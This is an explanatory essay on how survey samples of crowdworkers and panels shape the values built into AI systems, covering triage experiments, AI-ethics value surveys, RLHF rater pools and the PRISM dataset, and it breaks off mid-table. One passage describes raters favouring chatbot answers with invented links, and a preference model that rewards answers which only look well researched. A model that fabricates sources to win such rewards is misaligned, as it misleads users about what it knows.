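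The better of the two adaptive methods worked well for people who had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes when two options were close. It had little or no advantage when people's weights changed from question to question. Most of its advantage also disappeared when people decided by if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50 regardless of their exact age.

Both adaptive methods performed worst when simulated people with ten features to consider changed their preferences after 20 or 30 questions. Neither did better than asking random questions, and sometimes they did worse, because they had based later questions on answers that no longer applied. With five features, the better method recovered quickly.

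The COVID-19 experiment had 14 outcomes and an unfamiliar subject, so workers' preferences could easily have shifted during it. The adaptive method still performed better. Either the shifts were small or the method by Vayanos and colleagues handles them better than the two that Keswani and colleagues tried, but we can't tell which from the final vote.

### Who answered

Of the workers whose answers the team kept, 82% were white, 3% Black and 3% Hispanic. Seventy-eight percent were under 40, and only 6%, about 12 people, were 50 or over.

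Age matters more here than in most surveys because the policies differ in which age groups get a bed and which survive. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones, but old people, who had the most to lose from a policy that favours the young, were almost absent from the sample. Johnston and colleagues' workers may have leaned towards their own age group. Older people might also have put the young first, but the sample's twelve older workers are too few to show whether they would.

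The usual remedy is to give each person a weight (not to be confused with the weights on outcomes above):

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

The 2020 census counted 258.3 million adults in the United States, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Under Age 18 Declined Last Decade* (2021). The age groups from 50 upwards in the Maryland Department of Planning's *2020 Census Profile of General Population and Housing Characteristics*, which also covers the whole country, add up to 119.9 million people. That is 46.4% of adults, so each worker aged 50 or over would get a weight of 46.4 / 6, or about 7.7.

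| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 78% | 37.9% | 0.49 |
| 40 to 49 | 16% | 15.7% | 0.98 |
| 50 and over | 6% | 46.4% | 7.7 |
| Black | 3% | 12.4% | 4.1 |
| Hispanic | 3% | 18.7% | 6.2 |

The weights for race and Hispanic origin are rough because their population shares cover people of all ages, while the shares for age cover only adults.

Weighting has a cost in precision. If 12 people carry 46% of the total weight, each of them carries about 4%, and a single one of them changing an answer moves the result by four percentage points. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, devised by the statistician Leslie Kish. It is the size of the simple random sample that would give an equally precise estimate:

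$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is now the weight of person *i*. With the three age groups in the table, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.06 × 7.7² + 0.16 × 0.98² + 0.78 × 0.49², or about 3.9. Dividing 193 by 3.9 leaves about 50. The margin of error on a result near 50% would double, from about 7 points either way to about 14, and that is before adjusting for race, education or anything else.

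The formula is only a guide. The paper on *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting surveys, points out that it assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. If older people think differently about who should get a bed, which is the reason for weighting by age, the true loss of precision could be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

### What weighting can't repair

The oldest age band in the sample ran from 50 to 69. People aged 70 and over make up 14.5% of American adults, but weighting cannot add their views because the sample includes none of them, so the formula would divide by zero. Merging them with the 50-to-69 group avoids this, but then a 55-year-old's answers are used to represent an 85-year-old, who faces a very different risk from the disease.

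Combinations of traits raise the same difficulty. About 12 workers were 50 or over and about six were Black. If the two traits were unrelated in the sample, the expected number of Black workers aged 50 or over would be 0.4, so there were probably none. A researcher could still weight by age and race separately and get the right totals for both, even if nobody in the sample belonged to both groups.

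Even with a much bigger sample, weighting by the census might not help much. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews from three commercial online panels (not Mechanical Turk) and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points before weighting and about 6 points after the best method they tested. Samples of 8,000 were hardly more accurate than samples of 2,000.

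The choice of traits to adjust for mattered more than the statistical method. When Mercer and colleagues added political traits such as party to the usual demographic ones, estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46%. Researchers studying views on who should get a hospital bed would have no government benchmark against which to measure their error.

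All of this matters much less for testing the method, because each worker compared two policies derived from their own answers. A shortage of older people distorts the result only if the adaptive method works better or worse for them than for younger people.

### Whose policy was it?

Weighting by the US census is meant to make the sample represent the American public, but the simulated hospitals were British. If the policies were for the British public, the weights should come from the British census, and the sample would still include hardly any British people.

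The workshop paper instead presents the method as a tool for hospital triage committees, the small groups that set rules for allocating scarce equipment so that doctors don't have to make each life-or-death decision alone. A committee could adopt the recommended policy as its decision, but the paper describes using it as a starting point for further discussion as more realistic. Committee members are chosen for what they know or whom they represent, so a committee needs the right people rather than a membership that matches census shares.

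In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the researchers told workers to imagine that they were healthcare professionals, which makes the answers harder to interpret. A worker with no experience of critical care can say what they think is fair, but when asked to answer as a doctor, they may instead guess what doctors think. Their answer would then represent neither the public's view nor the profession's.

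This matters little for testing the software, which can learn a role's preferences if the worker plays the role consistently. But anyone who wanted to use the preferences would first have to decide whether they were the worker's own or the role's.

### Six and a half minutes

Each comparison showed two policies side by side with 14 outcomes each, or 28 figures, so the 21 comparisons contained 588 figures in total. The workers took an average of 6.5 minutes for the whole task.

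Even if workers spent none of that time on the instructions, they had less than 19 seconds per comparison, or about two-thirds of a second per figure. That is hardly enough to read the figures, let alone weigh 200 extra life-years against a lower chance of survival for people in their seventies. Workers in the kidney study had about 15 seconds per choice, but the patients they compared differed in at most three traits.

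The workers earned $2.50 for 6.5 minutes, or about $23 an hour, which was far more than most tasks on the platform paid, so low pay doesn't explain why they hurried. But someone who took 20 minutes would have earned only $7.50 an hour.

Johnston and colleagues removed only the fastest respondents, because stricter cut-offs would have left them with too few people. This is an awkward way to set a standard of attention, since the time someone needs to understand a comparison doesn't depend on how many participants the researchers need to keep. The final data left out 57 people, 23% of those recruited, and the average time of 6.5 minutes suggests that many of those who remained also read only part of what was on the screen.

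A worker who cares only about life-years saved can reasonably read just that line and choose the higher figure, and 19 seconds is enough time to do so. But a worker who finds 28 figures too many to take in may do the same. In both cases, the software will treat life-years as the only thing that matters to the worker.

The final vote can't reveal such a shortcut, and if anything the shortcut helps the method win. A linear model can easily learn the choices of someone who looks at the same line every time, and in the last comparison that person will look at that line again and prefer the policy that does better on it. The method could therefore win the vote among people who never understood most of the outcomes. Time is only indirect evidence of understanding, and comprehension scores like those researchers have collected for fairness rules in hiring would be better.

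One remedy is to show fewer outcomes. Nineteen seconds might be enough for four or five per policy, but choosing which outcomes to leave out is itself a value judgement. Dropping the survival rates by age, for instance, would leave life-years, which favour the young because they have more years to lose. The other remedy is to give people more time, which is expensive.

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, reports interviews with 13 people who influence how Los Angeles allocates housing to homeless people. Some of the interviewees had been homeless themselves. Each interview lasted 60 to 75 minutes, about ten times as long as the Mechanical Turk task, and participants received a $100 gift card if their employer allowed it.

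The interviewer showed the participants two policies produced by an AI system. One equalised the rate at which different racial groups got long-term supportive housing, and the other equalised the rate at which they got out of homelessness. A single policy is very unlikely to do both. This is the same sort of trade-off as in the COVID-19 experiment, but here the participants could ask what the figures meant and object to the choice. They were open to such a tool if people still had a part in the decisions, but they disagreed on how to design it.

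Thirteen interviews don't produce a set of weights that a computer can use, and nobody could interview 193 people this way for $2.50 each. But triage committees are small, so a method intended for them doesn't need hundreds of low-paid respondents once it has passed its test.

### Half of them said they worked in healthcare

In the sample, 49% of workers said they worked in healthcare. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.7 million people in healthcare occupations in 2022, or 9.3% of total employment. *Health Care Employment as a Percent of Total Employment*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the share at 12% in May 2024. The sample's figure is four or five times as high. A broad definition of healthcare, which might well include hospital receptionists, can explain only a few percentage points of the gap.

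Some self-selection seems likely, since workers on Mechanical Turk chose their own tasks and a survey about COVID-19 patients is more interesting to a nurse than to an accountant. But for self-selection alone to raise the share of healthcare workers from 12% to 49%, people in healthcare would have to have been about seven times as likely as others to take part. That is a large difference for a task that paid well and was open to people with no interest in medicine.

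Random clicking would also give a figure near 50% if the question was a simple yes or no, but it can't fully explain the 49% either. If the true share were 12%, about 97% of the sample would have had to click at random to produce 49%, and the final vote would then almost certainly have been closer than 94 to 61.

The researchers had told workers to imagine being healthcare professionals, so some who were hurrying through the form may have taken a question about their own job as part of the exercise. Others may have claimed to be healthcare workers because they thought the researchers wanted them and might otherwise reject their submission. Some accounts on the platform were also fraudulent. A mixture of self-selection and false answers seems the most plausible explanation, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

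If the 49% figure is accurate, the sample represents the public poorly and a triage committee somewhat better, although a healthcare job can mean anything from intensive care to medical billing. If it is largely false, the workers' reports of their own age and race may also be unreliable, and the weights in the table above depend on those reports. It is a bad idea to count someone's answers nearly eight times for being over 50 if they may have picked their age band at random.

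### Different values or noise?

The 193 workers produced 128 unique patterns of answers. Unique patterns can come from careless answers as well as from differences in values, so the count alone doesn't show how varied people's values are or that each person should be asked separately.

Suppose there were ten questions with two possible answers each, which allows 1,024 patterns of answers. If 193 people answered by tossing a coin, they would produce about 176 different patterns. The real figure, about 128, is well below that, so the answers contain some order. But 193 people with exactly the same values would also produce about 128 patterns if each gave the wrong answer by mistake a little over a quarter of the time. With more questions, a lower error rate would produce the same number.

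An error rate of a quarter is high but not absurd for people reading 28 figures in 19 seconds. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney study in which people saw some pairs of patients repeatedly, and for certain pairs 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. At an 18% error rate, workers with identical values would produce about 90 patterns of answers in the ten-question example. The workers in the COVID-19 experiment therefore either made more mistakes than that or had some real differences of opinion, and quite likely both.

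Counting the different patterns of answers won't separate unusual values from careless answers, because one slip in ten answers creates a new pattern, just as a different view of what old people are owed does. Asking some of the questions twice would work better, since someone with unusual values will tend to repeat the same answer, while someone who clicked without reading will often give a different one.

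## Ranking AI values: crowdworkers, a census-matched public and AI practitioners

The kidney and COVID-19 studies surveyed only Mechanical Turk workers, so we can't tell how much their answers differed from those of patients or the wider public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of Americans who took the same survey. The survey company Qualtrics recruited 743 people to match the census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 were crowdworkers from Clickworker, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. The other 175 were AI practitioners, most of whom had answered an open call on Twitter.

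The team included crowdworkers partly to see whether they could stand in for the public. If they could, a company could get answers to questions about values in an afternoon, for a few dollars per person.

### Three ways to ask about a value

The survey covered 12 values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, social good, dignity, solidarity, inclusiveness and sustainability. Most came from published guidelines on AI ethics. Pilot participants didn't understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence" well, so the team replaced them with "safety" and "social good". It also used "human autonomy" instead of "autonomy" so that people wouldn't think of self-driving cars.

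Participants first picked the five values they thought most important for AI systems in general. They then rated seven of the values on a five-point scale, each time for a particular system. One system predicted whether a clinic's patients had a disease, another whether a bank's loan applicants would repay, a third which advertisements people would respond to, and a fourth which films they would enjoy. Finally, participants chose between two values in conflict. For example, they were told that treating all people equally might make a system's predictions less accurate, and chose whether the developers should prioritise fairness or performance.

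These tasks measure different things. Participants have to pick five of the 12 values whether they think all of them are vital or none matters much, so the picks show only relative importance. Ratings can show how important people think each value is, but they also let people call everything important, and most participants did. The conflict questions make people give something up, as the kidney comparisons did.

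Each description of a system came with a question about what kind of system it was, and the team dropped anyone who got more than one of the four questions wrong. This removed 20% of the crowdworkers, leaving 607, and 20% of the practitioners, leaving 140. It also removed 31% of the census-matched sample, leaving 516 of the original 743 people. The remaining 516 may no longer have matched the census.

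*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (2026) compared online survey sources with 13,053 respondents in total and found a similar trade-off. Samples recruited to demographic quotas were closer to the population, even on attitudes, but their respondents answered less carefully, largely because more of them used phones. Two simple attention checks at the start improved the answers without making the samples less representative, so the exclusions by Jakesch and colleagues may have done little harm.

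### How far the crowdworkers were from the public

In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The Clickworker respondents made similar picks, except that fewer chose accountability. The practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

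The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated a value than the census-matched sample did, after adjusting for the system in question and for respondents' gender, race, age, education, politics, experience of discrimination, and familiarity with machine learning and user research. The scale appears to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point question would be 0.25.

| Value | Clickworker crowdworkers | AI practitioners |
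|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.06 | −0.057 |
| Accountability | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Autonomy | −0.041 | 0.005 (not significant) |
| Transparency | −0.032 | −0.09 |
| Safety | −0.020 (not significant) | −0.057 |
| Performance | 0.002 (not significant) | −0.052 (not significant) |
| Privacy | 0.005 (not significant) | −0.08 |

On average, the crowdworkers rated the seven values about 0.03 lower than the public did, and the practitioners rated them about 0.06 lower. The crowdworkers' largest gap from the public, on fairness, is equivalent to one crowdworker in four marking it a single step lower. The choice of system made a bigger difference, since people rated fairness 0.18 lower for the film recommender than for the bank.

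Jakesch and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers resemble the general public in their priorities. The two groups did rank the values in a similar order, but their ratings matched only on safety, performance and privacy. Crowdworkers rated fairness, accountability, autonomy and transparency as less important than the public did. They were no closer to the public than the practitioners were on fairness, and they were further away on autonomy. The survey's definition of accountability included a way to appeal against a decision. A developer who used these crowdworkers as a proxy for the public would therefore slightly underrate protections such as being able to appeal when a computer rejects a loan application.

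The gaps also remained after the adjustment for demographics and politics, so reweighting crowdworkers by age or race wouldn't remove them. The traits, the system and the sample together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. People of the same age, race, education and politics still disagreed widely, so a platform could attract an unusual selection of them.

#### Do practitioners care more about fairness or less?

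The practitioners picked fairness more often than the public but rated it lower. They gave lower ratings to almost everything, and before any adjustment the gap was largest for privacy, safety and performance, so fairness ranked higher among their priorities than among the public's. A company that asked its engineers only to pick five values would conclude that they were especially keen on fairness, but it might conclude the opposite if it asked only for ratings.

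Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference between practitioners and the public on fairness. Liberals were more likely to choose fairness, and 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample. The 140 practitioners had answered a call on Twitter for a survey about AI ethics, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Practitioners in general may therefore be further from the public than this sample was.

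#### Where a small gap could change the answer

Crowdworkers, the census-matched public and AI practitioners all put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. With majorities like these, a somewhat skewed sample still shows which value most people rank higher.

The groups differed significantly on only one conflict, fairness against performance, where the census-matched sample split almost evenly. The paper is inconsistent about the crowdworkers. According to the text, they favoured performance less often than the public did, but their regression coefficient, 0.152, implies the opposite. It has the same sign as the coefficient for the medical system, where people favoured performance, and the opposite sign to the one for liberal politics, which was associated with favouring fairness. The regression is probably right, since it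 also fits the crowdworkers' lower ratings of fairness. If so, a developer who polled Clickworker could have found a majority for performance that the public didn't share.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest using the results to prompt debate, rather than letting such a majority decide policy directly. They say a product team that goes against a widely held preference should have to give its reasons.

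### Matching the census without matching the attitudes

More recently, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares how two samples answered the Sentience Institute's survey on AI in November and December 2024. The polling company Ipsos supplied 1,099 Americans who closely matched the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. Prolific, the platform that supplied Keswani and colleagues' interviewees for their kidney study, provided 1,510 participants through its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and race.

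| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 39% | 36.5% |
| Female | 51% | 50% |
| White | 60% | 64% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The Prolific sample met its quotas, except that it included too few Hispanic people. It was less representative on most traits without quotas. Its members were more educated, more liberal and less religious, and only 6% reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% of the Ipsos sample.

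After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. Prolific respondents showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. Their support for banning sentient AI (AI that can have feelings) was nine points lower. A majority in both samples supported the ban, but a nine-point difference could easily change the result on a more divided question.

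Pauketat and colleagues then checked whether differences in the samples' make-up explained their different attitudes. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which estimates how strongly each trait is associated with an attitude and calculates how big the gap would be if the samples differed only in those traits. For moral concern, the Ipsos average was 2.94 and the Prolific average was 2.51. Differences in traits, including politics and exposure to AI, explained 4.3% of that gap.

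For perceived threat, adjusting for participants' traits would have moved the Prolific result further from the Ipsos one. The Ipsos average was 4.72 and the Prolific average 4.47, a gap of 0.25. Judging by their traits, the Prolific participants should have felt slightly more threatened than the Ipsos participants, by about 0.10, so the unexplained gap is about 0.35.

Quotas set how many 65-year-olds are in a sample, but not which ones. Those who sign up to answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with computers than other people their age. This may do little damage to a survey about kidneys, but in a survey about AI, how people entered the sample is closely related to what the researchers want to measure.

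#### Is the other sample right?

The comparison uses Ipsos as the standard, but Ipsos also recruited from online panels that people had volunteered to join. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to other pollsters, Langer (2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research's advice against any claim of "representativeness" for such samples. The same caution applies to the Qualtrics sample that Jakesch and colleagues used to represent the public.

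Some of the gap could come from careless answers in the Ipsos sample. Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six attitude indices that Pauketat and colleagues analysed, so they saw more of a mind in AI, cared more about its treatment and felt more threatened by it. One person can consistently hold all of these views, but people who tend to click "agree" would produce much the same pattern, and the study of nine online sources suggests that quota samples contain more inattentive people. We can be fairly confident that the two samples differ, but less confident that the whole gap is due to error in the Prolific sample.

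For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues recruited about 600 people on Prolific to help set objectives for how chatbots should answer questions about mental health. The sample roughly matched American adults on gender, age and political party, but only 19% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of the public in a 2023 Pew survey. Protestants were also underrepresented (31% against 46%), as were Hispanic people (6% against 19%).

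This skew may not have affected the objectives much. At least 96% of participants supported each final set, and support was at least 92% in every subgroup that Konya and colleagues examined, including groups with different opinions of AI. When people who worry about AI and people who don't both support an objective, the proportion of each in the sample makes little difference. But the same 600 people would be a poor sample for a question such as how cautious a chatbot should be, if the answer depends on how much someone worries about AI.

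Matching on more traits helps, but random recruitment helps more, although it also costs more. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared volunteer samples with panels recruited at random and found the volunteer samples about half as accurate.

### Who the Mechanical Turk workers were

Findings about Clickworker and Prolific don't automatically apply to Mechanical Turk. Jakesch and colleagues cite Huff and Tingley's *Who are these people?* (2015) as earlier evidence that crowdworkers resemble the public, but that study covered the demographics and political preferences of Mechanical Turk respondents, not their values for AI.

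The workers were younger and more educated than the public. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* compared 984 of them with respondents to a national health survey. The workers were 19.9 years younger on average, 50% had completed college compared with 26% of the survey respondents, and 78% had a job compared with 49%. They were also more often white or Asian and less often female, although they were spread across the states much as the population is. The 393 workers with Amazon's "Masters" status differed significantly from the others only in including more women, so requesters who paid extra for Masters were not getting a sample closer to the public.

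The 2024 Prolific sample leaned the same way on religion and politics as the Mechanical Turk workers Berinsky and colleagues had surveyed. Online platforms in general seem to attract younger, more educated, more secular and more liberal people.

### Why an effect can carry over when a level doesn't

But there is good evidence that experiments often give similar results on Mechanical Turk and in national samples. The three that Berinsky and colleagues reran fit this pattern. Coppock (2019), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, repeated 12 experiments that other researchers had first run mostly on national samples. Most tested whether a message or a change of wording would shift people's opinions on subjects such as gun control, immigration or free trade.

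Across 40 pairs of effects from the 12 experiments, the correlation between the original results and the Mechanical Turk results was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the originals, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction. For three of the experiments, Coppock also had a new national sample from 2015, the same year as the Mechanical Turk runs, and there the correlation was 0.96.

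These results are about treatment effects (the difference a message or wording makes), whereas the gaps described earlier are in levels, such as the share of people who support a ban. A sample can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose researchers ask whether hospitals should use AI to decide who gets a bed, and half the respondents, chosen at random, first read that the AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors. Half the population is under 45, compared with 90% of the crowdworkers.

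| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under 45 | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| People 45 and over | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Population (half and half) | 45% | 55% | +10 points |
| Crowdworkers (90% under 45) | 57% | 67% | +10 points |

The crowdworkers' level of support is 12 points too high, enough to turn a minority into a majority, but the effect is exactly right. In general, the effect in a sample is the average of the effects in its groups:

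$$\text{effect in the sample} = \sum_g s_g \, \tau_g$$

where $s_g$ is group *g*'s share of the sample and $\tau_g$ is the effect on that group. If the effect is the same for every group, the shares make no difference because they always add up to 1. The formula for the level has the same form, but the groups' levels are 60% and 30%, so the shares matter a lot.

If the message instead lowers older people's support from 30% to 20%, the true effect in the population is zero, because the ten-point rise among young people cancels out the fall. The crowdworkers' support would still rise from 57% to 65%, so the researchers would wrongly report an effect of eight points in the population.

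#### How often effects differ between people

How well experiments on Mechanical Turk match those on national samples depends on whether messages affect different people in similar ways. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examined this with 27 pairs of experiments and 101,745 responses. The study compared 16 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology, on Mechanical Turk with the same groups in the national samples. The effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%, and never significantly in opposite directions. Within a single experiment, most groups reacted about equally strongly.

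*Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* also finds broadly similar effects among people who are eager to take surveys and people who are reluctant. This is useful because quotas cannot make up for a shortage of reluctant people.

The evidence that effects hardly vary is a little weaker than it first looked. Coppock's 2019 paper tested for such variation and reported a chance of about 60% of detecting a moderate amount (a standard deviation of 0.1 on the paper's scale). A later *Errata* corrected this to about 15%. The test would therefore usually miss variation of this size, such as a message moving half the people by 0.3 and the other half by 0.1. The correction doesn't affect the close match between the samples.

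The match was worse in some other experiments. Coppock cites work by Krupnikov and Levine on treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others. The correlation between their Mechanical Turk results and those from the polling company YouGov was only 0.41.

### When the effect is the value

This record does not cover the surveys that supply weights to AI systems, though many of them resemble experiments. A researcher varies a patient's age, measures how much that changes people's choices, and calls the result the effect of age.

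But unlike the effect of a message, this effect measures how much people prefer younger patients, which is the value the survey was designed to collect. There is no reason to expect it to be the same for everyone. Hannan and colleagues, for example, found that Democrats and Republicans differed over people who grew up poor, which means $\tau_g$ differed between the two groups.

Coppock and colleagues say that their 27 pairs do not include experiments "used primarily for measurement", such as conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented cases whose traits the researcher varies. The kidney survey was similar. The best evidence for Mechanical Turk samples therefore does not cover the kind of study that AI developers would most want covered.

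Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people under 45 would give a kidney to a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 70-year-old, but only 20% of older people would. In a population split evenly at 45, the 70-year-old wins with 55% of the votes. Among crowdworkers who are 90% under 45, the 30-year-old wins with 65%, and an algorithm that used their scores to break ties would always choose the patient that most of the population would not. In reality, many older people may well want younger patients to go first.

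## Training language models: who rated the answers

The kidney and COVID-19 studies ran their algorithms only in simulation. Crowdworkers have had a more direct effect on chatbots, because companies train chatbots on paid raters' choices between answers and then offer the trained models to the public. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, collected such choices, mostly on Mechanical Turk.

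### How a vote becomes a reward

A worker typed a message to the model, asking for help with anything that involved only text. Two answers appeared, the worker picked the better one, and the conversation went on from there. A typical conversation included about four of these choices. Over the whole project, workers chose the more helpful answer about 118,000 times. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer about 44,000 times, which counted in training as the worse of the two.

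The kidney survey had only eight types of patient, so each could have its own score. Two chatbot answers are almost never identical, so a list of scores for old answers wouldn't help with new ones. Bai and colleagues instead trained a second language model, called a preference model, to read a conversation and give its last answer a score *r*. The scores predict how often a worker would choose answer A over answer B:

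$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney study, with each score $p$ rewritten as $e^r$. A gap of 1.44 in $r$ between two answers means that about 81% of workers would pick the higher-scoring one.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers many messages, the preference model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers. If the raters liked long answers or polite refusals, the chatbot can learn to produce them on subjects that none of the raters discussed.

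Bai and colleagues found that the scores predicted the workers' choices well. They expect users to prefer the trained model at the predicted rate if the workers represent those users well, which is doubtful with so few workers.

### About twenty people

The team invited US workers with Amazon's "Masters" status. It also tried workers without that status and workers abroad, but their work looked considerably worse in spot-checks. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so the team assessed only them. It judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge answers well. It did not select workers based on whether they agreed with the researchers or with other workers.

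Those who passed joined a group of about 30 "select" workers, who regularly received the most important tasks. About half of the group came from Upwork, a freelancing site where clients can pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers still supplied about 80% of the data overall, because they took on more tasks and being paid by the task encouraged quick conversations.

Kish's formula gives a rough idea of how few opinions this represents. Suppose that 20 people supplied 80% of the choices in equal parts and another 123 supplied the rest, for a total of 143, the number of workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. The effective number of people is then about 31. More choices from the same 20 wouldn't raise it much, because they would only measure those workers' preferences more precisely.

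| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| Aged 55 or over | 16% | 0% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 9% | 4% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

The general workers mainly tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the judgements of what counts as helpful came largely from the select group. Of its 28 members, one was Black (4 per cent), one was Hispanic (4 per cent) and none was over 54. The published table has no rows for politics or religion.

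When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the trained model described US law and public opinion. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model probably focused on the US because US-based workers trained it in English.

### What the workers were told

Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but they gave more direction than this suggests. They told workers that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, always be polite, and never condone anything obviously bad or illegal. One worked example was about introducing a new dog to a cat. The good answer advised doing this slowly and giving each animal a safe place to retreat to. The bad answers included an invented statistic, an invented website and a claim that the assistant had a son who was good with animals. The researchers also talked to the select workers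 every day on a messaging channel and discussed difficult cases with them.

All this makes the answers more consistent, but it also mixes the researchers' values with the workers'. A worker who votes against an assistant that pretends to have a son may be expressing their own view, or may just be following the instructions.

The instructions warned workers that the model had no internet access and often made up web addresses, yet workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. They seem to have failed to check the links, rather than to have held an unusual view of honesty. Bai and colleagues conclude that once a model's mistakes become subtle enough, human raters stop penalising them. A preference model trained on such votes can reward answers that merely look well researched.

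### Agreeing 63% of the time

Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on the better answer in about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Bai and colleagues call this rate poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect that these comparisons were harder than average.

If every comparison had one right answer, and researchers and workers each found it independently with the same probability *p*, they would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 0.63 would then give a *p* of about 0.76, so each group would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Alternatively, the two groups may have wanted different things from a chatbot, and neither may have been wrong.

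At least some of the workers' disagreement with the researchers may have been error. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on workers' votes. Averaging over many votes removes individual mistakes but would preserve a taste that most workers shared.

Researchers usually settle the question by having several people judge the same answers, but each comparison in Anthropic's data has one rater, and the released version doesn't show which worker made which choice. The team did have workers review one another's conversations, but agreement was a bad measure of quality. Workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, so filtering by agreement would have removed some of the most thoughtful people.

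*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors in 2022 through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them partly because their rankings and their judgements of sensitive content matched those of its researchers. More than half were based in Southeast Asia, and three-quarters were under 35. High agreement in such a group is partly a result of how the company picked it, and raters add less to what the researchers already think when they have to match them more closely.

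### From experiment to product

Bai and colleagues say their goal was to evaluate training techniques, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They also say that researchers alone shouldn't decide how deployed models behave, and suggest that an independent organisation could collect the data, with a wider range of people helping to decide how. Freedman and colleagues took much the same position on the kidney weights.

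Anthropic released its data, so other companies could train on it. Chalkidis reports that Meta used it, along with other public data, to start training the preference models for its Llama 2 chatbot while it was still collecting its own comparisons. Meta eventually collected about 1.4 million, so Anthropic's workers may have had little effect on the final product. Still, judgements that a few dozen people supplied for an experiment went into another company's product within about a year, and nobody asked whether those people were suitable for that purpose.

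### Changing who chooses

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who rates the answers. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific rather than Mechanical Turk. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then had up to six conversations each with language models, for a total of 8,011. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. The UK and US samples were matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained.

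The researchers then ran a simulation in which a small panel picks one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated that model. They also drew panels of 100 from men only, from white people only, and from people aged 45 or over.

Small panels were more likely to pick a model that people in general liked less. All-male panels did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did slightly better for the sample as a whole than representative ones, but they left non-white participants worse off.

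The result for white panels looks odd, since you would expect a representative panel to represent everybody best. An example with invented ratings shows how this result can happen.

| | White people (70%) | Non-white people (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 55 | 65.5 |
| Model B | 66 | 60 | 64.2 |

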